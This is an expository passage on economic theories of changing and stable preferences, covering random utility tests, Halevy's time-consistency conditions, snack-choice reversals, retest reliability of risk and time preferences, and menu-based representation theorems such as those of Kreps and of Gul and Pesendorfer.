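One person's record cannot test this model, since each purchase may have its own utility function. The records of a whole population cannot test it either if everyone faces the same series of budgets. We need groups of people who face different series, and we have to assume that the budgets do not influence their tastes. Under the model, the share of people who make a given choice in one period must then be the same whatever budgets they face in the others. In one of Kashaev and Aguiar's examples, half of the people choose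 from a certain part of their first budget if they will later face one budget, but only a third do so if they will later face another. The choices in each period would pass a random utility test on their own, but no distribution of changing tastes can explain them together.

The assumption that budgets do not influence tastes rules out habits. If cheap coffee in March gives people a taste for it, their choices in June will depend on March prices. A failed test could therefore mean that people have formed habits, even if everyone maximises a utility function in every period.

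If we also assume that each person's utility function stays the same, we return to a test like GARP for each person's record. Researchers without data that follow the same people over time sometimes pool several years of choices as if they were all made in one period. Kashaev and Aguiar show that pooling can make a population fail the random utility test even when its choices are consistent with their dynamic model.

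### Couples and single people

Many surveys record what a household buys but not who wanted it. A couple's purchases may therefore look like those of one person with changing tastes, even if neither partner's tastes have changed.

Adams (2013), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, tested a model of household spending on Spanish data that covered up to two years of each household's purchases. The model uses a *discount factor*, which measures how much a person values utility one quarter later compared with utility now. When each household was assumed to have stable tastes and one constant discount factor, the model fitted only 0.13 per cent of households. It fitted about 98 per cent when husband and wife could have different discount factors, each still constant.

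A small difference in patience between partners is enough to make the household's priorities drift. If one partner's discount factor is 1 and the other's is 0.975, the less patient partner's wishes lose 2.5 per cent of their relative weight every quarter, and the couple gradually buys more of what the more patient partner likes. Three quarters of the households that fitted the model needed a difference no larger than this. However, the second model's success rate is weaker evidence than the first's would be, because randomly generated purchases would have fitted the second model about half the time and the first almost never.

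When economists estimate how much each partner in a couple consumes, for example to measure poverty within households, they often assume that people have the same preferences in a couple as they would if single. *It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) tests this assumption without data on who consumed what or on the same people before and after they moved in together.

The test compares couples with single men and single women over three periods and three groups of goods. It assumes that each person's tastes stay the same throughout, and that couples never buy a basket when they could afford one that both partners would prefer. It uses single people's purchases to infer what the partners would want. Suppose a single man's purchases reveal a preference for his period 2 basket over his period 1 basket, and a single woman's reveal a preference for her period 3 basket over her period 1 basket. If the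 man and woman in a couple have these same preferences, they should not have bought their period 1 basket when they could have afforded their period 2 and period 3 baskets combined.

Hubner sorts single people into 64 types and couples into 512 types, according to which of their baskets they could have afforded at the other periods' prices. A type of couple can be combined with a type of single man and a type of single woman in more than two million ways, but only 2,996 of these combinations are compatible with people having the same preferences whether single or partnered. Hubner then tests whether some mixture of the 2,996 could produce the observed share of each type. A low p-value in the table means that the data would be unlikely if single and partnered people had the same distribution of preferences.

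| Survey | Goods | Couples | Single people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, 2009, 2010 and 2012 | clothing, food and drink, recreation | 605 | 463 | 0.000 |
| Russian, ten sets of three years | dairy, bread, meat | 252 to 328 | 212 to 308 | 0.002 to 0.176 |
| Spanish, ten sets of three quarters | clothing, eating out, non-durables | 93 to 154 | 4 to 15 | 0.004 to 0.498 |

Hubner concludes that all three surveys provide evidence against stable preferences, but only the Dutch result is clear. The p-value was below 0.05 in two of the ten Russian comparisons and four of the ten Spanish ones, and the Spanish comparisons included very few single people. When Hubner split the Dutch sample by age and education, the test still rejected stable preferences for all three age groups without a college education but, among college-educated people, only for the middle-aged group. Results were more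 mixed for goods that couples can share, such as housing and transport, and when Hubner allowed for tastes to affect total spending.

Even the Dutch result does not show that living with a partner changes what people want. The hypothesis tested is that single and partnered people have the same mix of preferences, and this could be false because of who finds a partner. If people who love eating out tend to stay single longer, the two groups will have different tastes even though nobody's tastes have changed.

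## What it means for preferences to be stable over time

So far, stable tastes have meant that one utility function fits a person's choices in every period. This condition becomes ambiguous when the options have dates. Suppose a child says on Sunday that he would rather have two sweets on Tuesday than one on Monday. When Monday comes, he takes the one sweet. If he had been offered one sweet on Sunday or two on Monday, he would have taken the one then too. His ranking of "one sweet on Monday" and "two sweets on Tuesday" has reversed, but on both days he prefers one sweet now to two tomorrow. Whether his tastes have changed depends on which of these rankings we mean.

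### Three conditions

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three conditions that earlier research had often run together. Suppose we ask a student to make three choices.

- *Immediate choice*, in week 0: $100 now or $105 in a week.
- *Plan*, also in week 0: $100 in week 4 or $105 in week 5.
- *Final choice*, in week 4: $100 now or $105 in a week.

*Stationarity* requires a person's immediate choice to match her plan, *time consistency* requires her plan to match her final choice, and *time invariance* requires her immediate choice to match her final choice.

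Let (x, s) be a payment of $x at date s, and let ≽ₜ be the person's ranking at date t. The following conditions apply to all amounts x and y, all delays a and b, and all dates t and s with s later than t.

- Stationarity: (x, t + a) ≽ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, s + a) ≽ₜ (y, s + b).
- Time invariance: (x, t + a) ≽ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, s + a) ≽ₛ (y, s + b).
- Time consistency: (x, s + a) ≽ₜ (y, s + b) if and only if (x, s + a) ≽ₛ (y, s + b).

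Here are the answers of four imaginary students.

| | Immediate choice | Plan | Final choice | Answers fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $105 | $105 | $105 | all three conditions |
| Ben | $100 | $105 | $100 | time invariance only |
| Carla | $100 | $105 | $105 | time consistency only |
| Dev | $105 | $105 | $100 | stationarity only |

One set of answers can show that a student violates a condition but not that she satisfies it, because each condition covers all amounts and dates.

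No student in the table satisfies exactly two of the three conditions, and Halevy proves that nobody can. Suppose a person's preferences are stationary and time consistent. By stationarity, (x, t + a) ≽ₜ (y, t + b) holds exactly when (x, s + a) ≽ₜ (y, s + b) does. By time consistency, that holds exactly when (x, s + a) ≽ₛ (y, s + b) does. The first and last statements are therefore equivalent, which is time invariance. The other two cases work the same way, because each condition is an equivalence between two of these three statements, and any two of the equivalences imply the third.

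### What a single session leaves out

In many experiments on patience, subjects report only their immediate choice and their plan, in one session. Ben and Carla would give identical answers. A researcher who infers from these answers that both will abandon their plans in week 4 is right about Ben but wrong about Carla. The inference relies on time invariance, under which people are time consistent if and only if their preferences are stationary. According to Halevy, most of the literature has made this assumption implicitly.

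Ben might have a *present bias*, an extra preference for immediate rewards. The usual model multiplies the value of all later rewards by a number β below 1. (It also applies an ordinary discount for each week of delay, which we can ignore.) The model is common, and *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) draws on 86 studies of it. If Ben's β is 0.9, he values $100 now at 100 and $105 next week at 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, so he takes the $100. He values $100 in week 4 at 90 and $105 in week 5 at 94.5, so he plans to wait. But when week 4 arrives, the $100 is immediate, so he takes it.

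Carla has no present bias, but in week 0 she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the researcher will break all his promises. An immediate $100 is worth 100 to her, and every promised payment is worth 0.9 times its amount. In week 0 she therefore values the payments the same way Ben does. By week 4 she has seen classmates receive their money and trusts the researcher, so she values the two payments at 100 and 105 and waits, as she planned.

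We would also misjudge Dev from a single session. His answers in week 0 are stationary, so he seems likely to keep to his plan, but in week 4 his rent is due and he needs the cash.

### Which condition is stability of taste?

Stationarity concerns a person's ranking at one moment, so it isn't a kind of stability over time. Time invariance is closest to what economists usually mean by stable tastes. When we tried to fit one utility function to the coffee drinker's purchases in March and June, we assumed that she ranked drinks for immediate consumption the same way in both months. We didn't ask what she had planned in March to drink in June. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, likewise distinguish stable preferences from consistent ones, and note that someone with a present bias can have preferences that are stable but inconsistent, as Ben's are.

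A person can also be time consistent even if her time-relative preferences change. For example, the man who swapped his guitar for a keyboard in March and swapped back in June would be time consistent if he had always wanted a keyboard for the spring and a guitar from June. Only his ranking of "a keyboard now" and "a guitar now" would have changed.

Time invariance as Halevy defines it is slightly too strict as a definition of stable tastes. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want wine every day. She had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows she will have some in nine days. She prefers wine to no wine today, but prefers no wine ten days from now, the day after that later glass. When the tenth day comes, she still prefers no wine. She is time consistent, but she violates stationarity and time invariance.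 Yet it would be odd to say her taste in wine had changed, since on every day she likes wine if she hasn't just had some.

Schwarz concludes that Halevy's framework assumes *separability*, meaning that a person's ranking of two dated options doesn't depend on what she gets before and after them. Halevy denies imposing any such restriction. The proof is sound either way, and the wine drinker is not a counterexample because she violates two conditions together. But Schwarz is right that a failure of time invariance may reflect what else a person has had rather than a change in her tastes. If she ranked whole histories, including the past, she could satisfy a version of time invariance and be time consistent without being stationary.

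The wine drinker is reasonable, so rationality does not require stationarity. It doesn't require time invariance either, since people may come to like different things. Time consistency is a more plausible requirement, but as a general rule it would make it irrational to change our minds about any dated option, even after learning something new. Someone who bought an opera ticket and then unexpectedly lost her taste for opera would also count as irrational. Schwarz considers the requirement only for people whose basic preferences don't change, and grants it for the sake of argument. Ben is the clearest example of such a person violating it, because he overturns his own plan without having learned anything new. Those who think him irrational must hold that a person's rankings at different times ought to agree, and he could reply that he does what he prefers each week.

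### Halevy's experiment

Halevy put the three choices to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They attended weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip. Each student filled in a list of twelve choices between $100 at one date and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. The line at which she switched to the later payment showed how much she needed to be paid to wait. In week 0 she completed one list comparing payment that week with payment the next, and another comparing weeks 4 and 5. In week 4 she again completed the list comparing payment that week with payment the next. A die roll determined which line counted. A few students in each class received payments on this scale, and the rest received payments from similar lists based on $10.

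In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether a student's plan or her final choice would count. This gave her a reason to take both seriously, but also to answer both the same way so that the toss would make no difference. Halevy therefore ran a second experiment in which only the final choice, made in week 5, counted, and students did not know beforehand that they would choose again. After excluding students who missed the later session or gave unusable answers, Halevy analysed 117 students in the main experiment and 59 in the second. The table shows how their answers to the $100 lists fit the conditions.

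| Answers fit | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

On this count, 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the second were time consistent. The count is strict, because it treats a student who switches at $104 on one list and $105 on another as having changed, although someone who is indifferent at that point could easily switch at either amount. If we ignore differences of one line, the shares rise to 60 and 56 per cent, and the number of students who fit none of the conditions falls from 24 to 12 in the main experiment and from 16 to 9 in the second.

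Inferring consistency from the week 0 answers alone would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students in the main experiment and 15 of the 59 in the second. Of the 40, 15 violated stationarity but kept to their plans, and 25 satisfied it but departed from their plans. Only three students in the main experiment and five in the second fitted Ben's pattern, in which a constant present bias leads a person to change the plan.

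Dev's pattern was more common. Most of the students who satisfied only stationarity had become less patient by the time of the final choice. Halevy suggests that some were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, and only four of them were time invariant. A student whose rent is due may want exactly what she wanted a month earlier, but need money more urgently to get it. Her choices violate time invariance, although her fundamental preferences haven't changed.

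Carla's distrust may also have been real. The *Supplement to "Time Consistency"* reports an earlier experiment with smaller payments, which two groups began a week apart. Four of the 28 students in the first group were time consistent without being stationary, but none of the 30 in the second group were. Halevy conjectures that students came to trust the experimenters as the study went on.

### Changing a plan without changing tastes

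To test time consistency, Halevy compared each student's plan with her final choice. But a student may depart from her plan because she learned something in the meantime, so a departure doesn't by itself show that her preferences are time-inconsistent.

In a 1998 study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, people chose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for delivery a week later, and about 50 per cent chose the healthy one. When the snacks arrived, the researchers unexpectedly let everyone choose again, and only about 20 per cent chose the healthy one. Far more people switched to the unhealthy snack than away from it. Many economists cite this as a standard case of time inconsistency, in which people plan to resist temptation and then give in to it.

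Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people who are all time consistent could produce the same result. Suppose that when the snacks arrive, a woman has an 80 per cent chance of feeling normal and preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. She has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged, in which case she prefers the healthy snack by 5 units. A week ahead, she doesn't know how she will feel. The expected advantage of the healthy snack is

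0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 > 0,

so she orders it. Four times out of five she will then want to switch. She gives in to nothing, and her utility for each snack in each condition is the same on both days. She has only found out which condition she is in.

To match the results of the whole study, Strack and Taubinsky suppose that 38 per cent of people are in her position and the other 62 per cent already know how they will feel. All of the first group and a fifth of the second order the healthy snack, which is about 50 per cent of people (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). A week later, only the 20 per cent who feel gorged choose it, and nobody switches from the unhealthy snack to the healthy one.

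The argument doesn't need the rare but powerful dislike in this example, which may look contrived. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, half the people always prefer the unhealthy snack. For each of the others, the healthy snack's advantage is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The average is 1, so they all order the healthy snack, and half of them later switch. The share choosing the healthy snack falls from 50 to 25 per cent, even though the uncertainty is symmetrical.

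We can observe how often someone prefers each snack, but not how strongly she prefers it in each state. Her utilities are state-dependent, like those of the husband whose wife faced an operation, and in both cases choices don't determine how large the utilities in one state are relative to those in another.

### When a broken plan is evidence

Some records do rule out time consistency. If the woman preferred the unhealthy snack in every condition she might be in, its expected utility would be higher, and she could not consistently have ordered the healthy one. But if there is any positive probability p that she will prefer the healthy snack, her plan can be consistent, provided that preference is more than (1 − p)/p times as strong as her preference for the unhealthy snack otherwise. For p = 0.2 the ratio must exceed 4, and in the example it is 5.

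Strack and Taubinsky prove that this rule extends to many options if they lie on a line, such as the share of a job to do this week. They assume that later preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that one share is best and shares on either side get worse the further they are from it. If we know the person's full ranking in advance, we can reject time consistency only if she ranked one option above another and later always ranks them the other way round. For example, someone who planned to do half the job this week would have to revise her plan in the same direction every time. If the options don't lie on a line, we can also reject time consistency based on some reversals between lotteries.

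Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised plans in which people always reversed a ranking in this way. But their result shows only what is logically possible. If p were 0.01, the rare preference would have to be more than 99 times as strong as the common one, which is hard to believe for a choice between snacks. A researcher who can defend a limit on the strength of such preferences could reject time consistency more often.

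The evidence is no better at ruling out inconsistency. If a person's later ranking sometimes differs from her plan, we can also describe her as having wanted something different beforehand.

Estimates of present bias depend just as heavily on assumptions about what people learn. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to divide a job equally between two periods, but on average does only 45 per cent of it in the first. The cost of effort in each period is proportional to the square of the effort, multiplied by a random factor. If the two factors are independent, have the same distribution and are both learned at the start of the first period, β is 0.82, a moderate present bias. Other assumptions about how the factors are related and when the person learns them fit the same data just as exactly, but under them β could be as low as 0.56 or as high as 1.53, which would be a bias towards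 the future.

One way to measure time inconsistency is to find out how strongly people prefer each option, in units whose value doesn't change. Strack and Taubinsky call this "pricing out" the alternatives. Suppose we ask the woman how much money, payable at some later date, she would give up to get her preferred snack instead of the other. A week ahead, she would give up $1 for the healthy snack. On the day, she would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack 80 per cent of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20 per cent of the time. The average value of the healthy snack over the unhealthy one on the day is 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20. A time-consistent person would have offered $0.20 in advance, but she offered $1, so we can reject time consistency.

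The method requires that the value of the money adds to the value of the snack, that we know how her utility depends on money, and that nothing she learns in the meantime changes what the money is worth to her. For small sums, we can reasonably treat utility as proportional to money. The third requirement is more plausible for money paid in several months than for cash today, which might be worth more to someone whose rent is due. This requirement is again a kind of state-independence, but it covers only one carefully chosen good, instead of every outcome as in Savage's theory.

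Strack and Taubinsky think that an experiment by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin plausibly meets these requirements. The experimenters asked people how much work they would do for various sums payable later. If someone would do a task next week for $9, but on average demands $10 when the task is immediate, her β is 0.9.

Another approach is to observe whether people keep to their plans. *Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) reports an experiment over several dates in which people often reversed their choices and also wanted to keep their options open. Someone unsure of her future tastes would want that flexibility, whereas someone who expected only temptation would have reason to avoid it.

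### Testing the same people again

If revised plans mainly reflected a lasting trait such as present bias, the same people should revise in the same way each time. Strack and Taubinsky cite a study of food choices in which people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food on one occasion correlated only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency on another. They square these figures and conclude that stable differences between people explain 4 to 11 per cent of the variation. That seems too low, because the square measures how well one occasion predicts the other. If each result is a stable trait plus independent noise, the trait's share of the variation is the correlation itself, or 20 to 33 per cent, which still leaves most of the variation to some other source.

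A *retest correlation* of this kind is 1 if people keep exactly the same relative positions and 0 if their earlier scores don't help predict their later ones. Changes that everyone shares don't affect it, so if a recession made everybody more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

Meier and Sprenger tested 203 people at a tax-filing centre in Boston in 2007 and again in 2008. Each person made 22 choices between $50 and a smaller, earlier payment. The delays were the same both times, so the study tested time invariance, not whether people kept to their plans. People made the same choice 73 per cent of the time, and the correlation between choices in the two years was 0.46. The correlation was 0.36 for estimates of present bias and 0.25 for estimates of how much people discounted each month of delay. Changes in income, employment or family did not predict whose answers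 would change.

These figures don't show how much people's tastes changed, because someone with fixed tastes who sometimes answers carelessly would also give different answers. Meier and Sprenger estimated how often people made such errors and found that the correlation between choices was high by that standard. But their estimate of error assumes everyone has the same tastes, so it may count real differences between people as mistakes, which would make the standard too easy to meet.

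We can separate random error from lasting changes in taste by varying the time between tests. Random error lowers the correlation between scores by the same amount whether the tests are a day or ten years apart, whereas lasting changes lower it more as time passes. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, used a model based on this difference to analyse 358 measures of attitudes to risk from 579,114 people. They estimated the *reliability* of each type of measure, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error.

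| Type of measure | Example | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | how willing people say they are to take risks | 0.61 |
| Frequency | how often people say they drink alcohol | 0.60 |
| Behavioural | choices between lotteries | 0.25 |

The standard gamble most resembles the behavioural measures, which are by far the least reliable. Low reliability can make people's attitudes to risk look much less stable than they are. Suppose a behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.25 and a retest correlation of 0.2 after several years. The correlation would have been only 0.25 even if attitudes had not changed at all, so the underlying attitudes have a correlation of about 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. Bagaïni and colleagues found some change but also long-term stability in all three types of measure, and correlations fell less steeply over time for behavioural measures than for the others. Measures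 that combine several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions.

They also found that different measures of risk preference hardly agree. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or less. Poor reliability explained little of this disagreement. A person's willingness to gamble for money may therefore be a separate taste from her willingness to take other risks, and one could change without the other.

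Tests of how people value delayed, uncertain or effortful rewards also suggest that error causes much of the instability. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations between three rounds of tests of 0.52 to 0.59 for delay, 0.38 to 0.61 for probability and 0.43 to 0.73 for effort. If tastes had drifted steadily, the correlation between the first and last rounds should have been the lowest, but it was not. A more direct check is to repeat a test immediately, before tastes can drift. In *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, Arfer and Luhmann (2017) retested people immediately and after a month, and describe the reliability of their time-preference measures as decent at both intervals.

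None of these methods can distinguish a mistake from a taste that comes and goes between tests. If the woman in the snack example took a food test on several randomly chosen days, her answers would depend on whether she felt gorged. A model like the one Bagaïni and colleagues used would count that variation as error, even though each answer correctly reported her taste at the time.

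## Representation theorems for people who foresee changing tastes

A person who expects to want something different next year can act on that expectation now. She may use something up before her tastes change, put money where she can't reach it, or pay to keep an extra option open. Choices like these are evidence of what she expects to want, and several representation theorems use them.

Strotz began the literature with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He asked whether people who choose the best plan for their future will keep to it if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that they generally won't, because the weight they give a future pleasure can depend on how far away it is as well as on its date. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in January as in August. But if the champagne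 also matters more to him the nearer it is, the plan he made in January may no longer be his best one in August.

In Strotz's model, people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate. They then give 1957 the same weight relative to 1958 whether they are choosing in 1956 or in 1957. Economists who write about "changing tastes" usually mean any departure from this case, which is called time inconsistency.

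### Three ways to plan

Nora has a bottle of port that she can open in year 1, 2 or 3. It improves with age, so drinking it would give her 6, 10 or 16 units of pleasure, respectively. Each year she gives full weight to pleasure that year and half weight to pleasure in any later year.

| | Open in year 1 | Open in year 2 | Open in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to her in year 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Value to her in year 2 | – | 10 | 8 |

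If Nora makes a *naive* choice, she follows whatever plan looks best at the time. In year 1 she plans to open the bottle in year 3, but in year 2 she changes her mind and opens it.

Strotz's second strategy, "consistent planning", is now usually called *sophisticated* choice. Nora rejects any plan she won't carry out and takes the best of the rest. She knows she would open the bottle in year 2 if she still had it, so waiting is worth only 5 to her, and she opens it in year 1.

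The third strategy is *precommitment*. Nora gives the bottle to her brother, who promises not to return it before year 3. This is worth 8 to her in year 1, and she would give up almost 2 units of pleasure that year to arrange it.

If Nora can't bind herself to a plan, foresight helps her only by the standards she has in year 1. Before year 1, she gave all three pleasures the same half weight because they all lay in the future, so she preferred opening the bottle in year 2 to opening it in year 1. By that earlier standard, the naive choice is better than the sophisticated one.

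Strotz thought precommitment was common. He had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. He thought uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often, and even leads them to pay to keep their options open.

### When the choices fit no ranking

Suppose Nora can open the bottle in only two of the three years. Given years 1 and 2, she opens it in year 1. Given years 2 and 3, she opens it in year 2. But given years 1 and 3, she waits until year 3. These choices form a cycle, and they are the same whether she is naive or sophisticated.

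The economist Peter Hammond called such choices incoherent because they don't correspond to any preference relation. In abstracts from 1976, collected on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page, he states that, under some special assumptions, a person's choices fit a preference relation exactly when she would choose the same things whether she was naive or sophisticated. He calls such a person's tastes "essentially consistent".

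Naive and sophisticated choices can coincide even if a person revises her plans. Suppose a woman has £90 to spend over three months, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she spends. In month 1 her utility is c₁·c₂·c₃, so she plans to spend £30 each month. In month 2 her utility is c₂²·c₃, so she spends £40 of the remaining £60 and leaves £20. If she had foreseen this, she would have known that two thirds of whatever she left would go on month 2 and one third on month 3. She would then have chosen c₁ to maximise

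c₁ · ⅔(90 − c₁) · ⅓(90 − c₁),

which is greatest when c₁ is £30. So she spends £30, £40 and £20 whether she is naive or sophisticated.

Someone with the single, unchanging utility function c₁³·c₂⁴·c₃² would spend the same amounts as this consumer, whatever the prices and income. In *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, Donaldson and Selden (1981) use a general version of this example and conclude that a consumer's demand can't confirm or refute a change of taste unless we greatly restrict the preferences she might have.

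Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call this kind of consumption *effectively consistent*. They find that it can arise from a much wider range of utility functions, and that a trader can't use such a consumer's changes of plan to drain her of money. Her tastes still change, but her purchases never show that in month 1 she wanted to spend £30 in month 2.

### Ranking menus

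A person's ranking of *menus* is a different kind of data that can reveal what she expects to want. A menu is a set of options from which she will choose one later. Kreps (1979) studied these rankings in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, where menus are called "opportunity sets". The rankings express her present preferences, so nobody has to observe her later choice.

Suppose a diner is choosing a restaurant for next week. If she knew whether she would want fish or meat, a restaurant that serves both would be exactly as good to her as one that serves only the one she would want. But suppose she thinks she is equally likely to want either.

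| | Fish | Meat |
|---|---|---|
| First mood | 10 | 4 |
| Second mood | 4 | 8 |

The fish restaurant has an expected utility of 7 and the meat restaurant 6. At a restaurant that serves both, she would have fish in the first mood and meat in the second, for an expected utility of 9. Her preference for the larger menu over either smaller one reveals that she is unsure what she will want.

Kreps's theorem concerns complete and transitive rankings of menus made from finitely many options. It assumes that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. It also assumes that if adding soup to a menu makes no difference, adding soup still makes no difference once the menu has been enlarged in some other way. If there is no mood in which soup would be better than both fish and meat, there is none in which it would be better than fish, meat and pasta. Rankings that satisfy these conditions are exactly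 those that we can represent by a sum over moods,

V(A) = p₁ · (best u₁ in A) + … + pₙ · (best uₙ in A),

where p₁ is the probability of the first mood and u₁ is her utility function in that mood.

The ranking of menus doesn't determine her probabilities, for the same reason that the husband's bets didn't determine his probabilities. If we raise the probability of one mood, lower that of the other, and rescale her utilities in each to compensate, every menu keeps its value.

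Two later papers avoid the problem by using more data. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) lets the probability of each mood depend on something observable, such as the weather, while the utilities in each mood stay the same. If the probabilities vary enough with the weather, a false set of probabilities that fits a sunny day won't add up to 1 on a rainy one, just as in Drèze's cases. The result assumes that the probabilities of the weather are known.

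Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, combine a person's ranking of menus with how often she later picks each option. Together, these data determine the probabilities and show whether she foresees her choices correctly. If the diner pays extra for a restaurant that serves meat but never orders any, she has misjudged her future tastes.

In Kreps's model, the diner chooses a menu once and then makes one choice from it. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the approach to saving and spending over an unlimited future, in which new, temporary tastes arrive in every period. Kraus and Sagi (2002) instead drop the completeness axiom. They show that a person who can rank only some of her future decisions must value flexibility if she also wants to be consistent over time.

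### Wanting fewer options

Kreps's first condition excludes Nora, who would rather be unable to open her bottle early. Someone who wants a smaller menu may expect to make a choice that she now opposes. The following rankings of three restaurants, one serving only salad, one only cake and one both, show how much we might infer.

| Ranking of menus | A possible explanation |
|---|---|
| {salad} ∼ {salad, cake} ≻ {cake} | she expects to choose salad |
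| {salad} ≻ {salad, cake} ∼ {cake} | she expects to choose cake |
| {salad, cake} ≻ {salad} ≻ {cake} | she is unsure what she will want |
| {salad} ≻ {salad, cake} ≻ {cake} | she expects to resist the cake, but with an effort |

The last ranking has other explanations. She may think there is an even chance that she will give in, which would also put the larger menu between the two smaller ones. She may also want to avoid regret, so a preference for fewer options does not prove temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models people who limit their options because they will later judge their choice with hindsight. An investor might prefer a fund with no choice of shares because she would otherwise blame herself for not picking the best one.

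### Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, used rankings of menus to prove a representation theorem for Strotz's theory. Strotz had assumed a utility function for each period and that people plan consistently. Gul and Pesendorfer instead derived a person's changing tastes and her expectations from her choices among menus in period 0, before she consumes anything.

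They need two axioms. One is that her ranking of menus is complete and transitive. The other, *no compromise*, is that for any menus A and B,

A ∪ B ∼ A or A ∪ B ∼ B,

where A ∪ B is the menu that contains every option in either. If she cares only about what she will end up choosing, and she expects to choose something in A, the options in B make no difference to her. The first two rankings of salad and cake satisfy this axiom and the last two violate it, so the theorem leaves out people who are unsure what they will want and people who expect to resist temptation at a cost.

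When there is only one later choice, the theorem yields two utility functions. U represents how she ranks single options now, and V represents how she expects to choose. The value of a menu is

W(A) = the highest U(a) among the options in A with the highest V.

She thus expects V to determine her later choice, and U breaks any ties.

We can construct V by considering two options at a time. Suppose she now prefers salad to cake. If {salad, cake} is as good as {salad}, she expects to be willing to choose the salad, so V(salad) is at least as high as V(cake). If {salad, cake} is only as good as {cake}, she expects to choose the cake, so V(cake) is higher. The no-compromise condition rules out a third case, and Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the resulting ranking is complete and transitive.

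The result for pairs extends to larger menus. Let *a* be the option that she likes best now among those in the menu with the highest V. The menu is a union of pairs, each consisting of *a* and one other option. By repeated use of the axiom, the menu is as good as one of these pairs. Each pair is as good as *a* alone, so the menu is too.

With more periods, each option on a menu consists of something to consume now and a menu for the next period. The theorem gives a V for every period, and each V may depend on what she has consumed before. It holds for any finite number of periods and possible consumption levels.

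### Reading off expectations

Before year 1, a sophisticated Nora could rank three arrangements for her bottle: locking it away until year 3, locking it away until year 2, or leaving it unlocked. She expects to open it in year 3 under the first arrangement, in year 2 under the second and in year 1 under the third, so she prefers the longer lock to the shorter one and the shorter one to no lock.

An observer who sees only this ranking can recover those expectations. If she prefers a lock until year 3 to one until year 2, she must expect to open the bottle in year 2 if it is unlocked then. If she prefers a lock until year 2 to no lock, she must expect to open an unlocked bottle in year 1. The observer doesn't need to know that she gives half weight to later pleasures, or assume anything about how she plans.

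The method can't always identify a single expected choice. If someone would be equally happy to attend an opera or a play, her ranking of menus may not reveal which she expects to choose. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore construct V so that it allows every choice she might expect. We can be sure only that she does not expect to choose anything V rules out.

Her expectations may also be wrong. A naive Nora thinks she will wait until year 3 under any of the three arrangements, so she is indifferent between them. Her ranking satisfies both axioms, and the theorem represents her as a patient person who expects to wait, but she opens the bottle in year 2.

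We also need her later choices to detect this mistake. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that her choices in each period maximise some objective, and add one condition, the *independence of redundant alternatives*. It requires a menu to be as good to her in period 0 as the option she will actually choose from it. Naive Nora violates it because she thinks a lock until year 2 is as good as having the port in year 3, but she will drink it in year 2. A person satisfies the condition if and only if her period 0 ranking has a representation in which V correctly describes all her later choices.

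The theorem so far allows V to be very strange. For example, someone could want to enter a large shop but not a small one, and then buy something that both sell. A further axiom limits V to something like present bias. Under this axiom, adding an option makes no difference if the menu already has one with the same current consumption and a future that she ranks higher in period 0. Nora satisfies it because in year 1 she still prefers year 3 to year 2 if she doesn't open the bottle right away. Each period's objective then comes from a utility function over whole sequences of consumption, and these functions differ only in how they trade off the present against the future.

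### Why the model fails with continuous choices

So far the person has had only finitely many options. If she can choose any amount between 0 and 1, and there are at least four periods, there may be no best plan among those she would carry out. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari discovered this problem in 1973. Gul and Pesendorfer give a version in which utility equals the amount consumed and later amounts again count half as much.

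1. In period 1 she picks a number *g* between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − *g*.
2. In period 2 she either consumes 1 and goes on to face a temptation in period 3, or consumes 0.4 and avoids it. If she avoids it, she gets 1 in each of the last two periods.
3. If she faces the temptation, she chooses in period 3 between *g* at once and 1 in period 4.

In period 3, the later unit is worth 0.5 to her, so she gives in if *g* is above 0.5. In period 2, she foresees whether she would give in. If she would, facing the temptation is worth 1 + *g*/2, which is never more than the 1.4 she gets by avoiding it, so she avoids it. If she would resist, facing it is worth 1.5, so she faces it.

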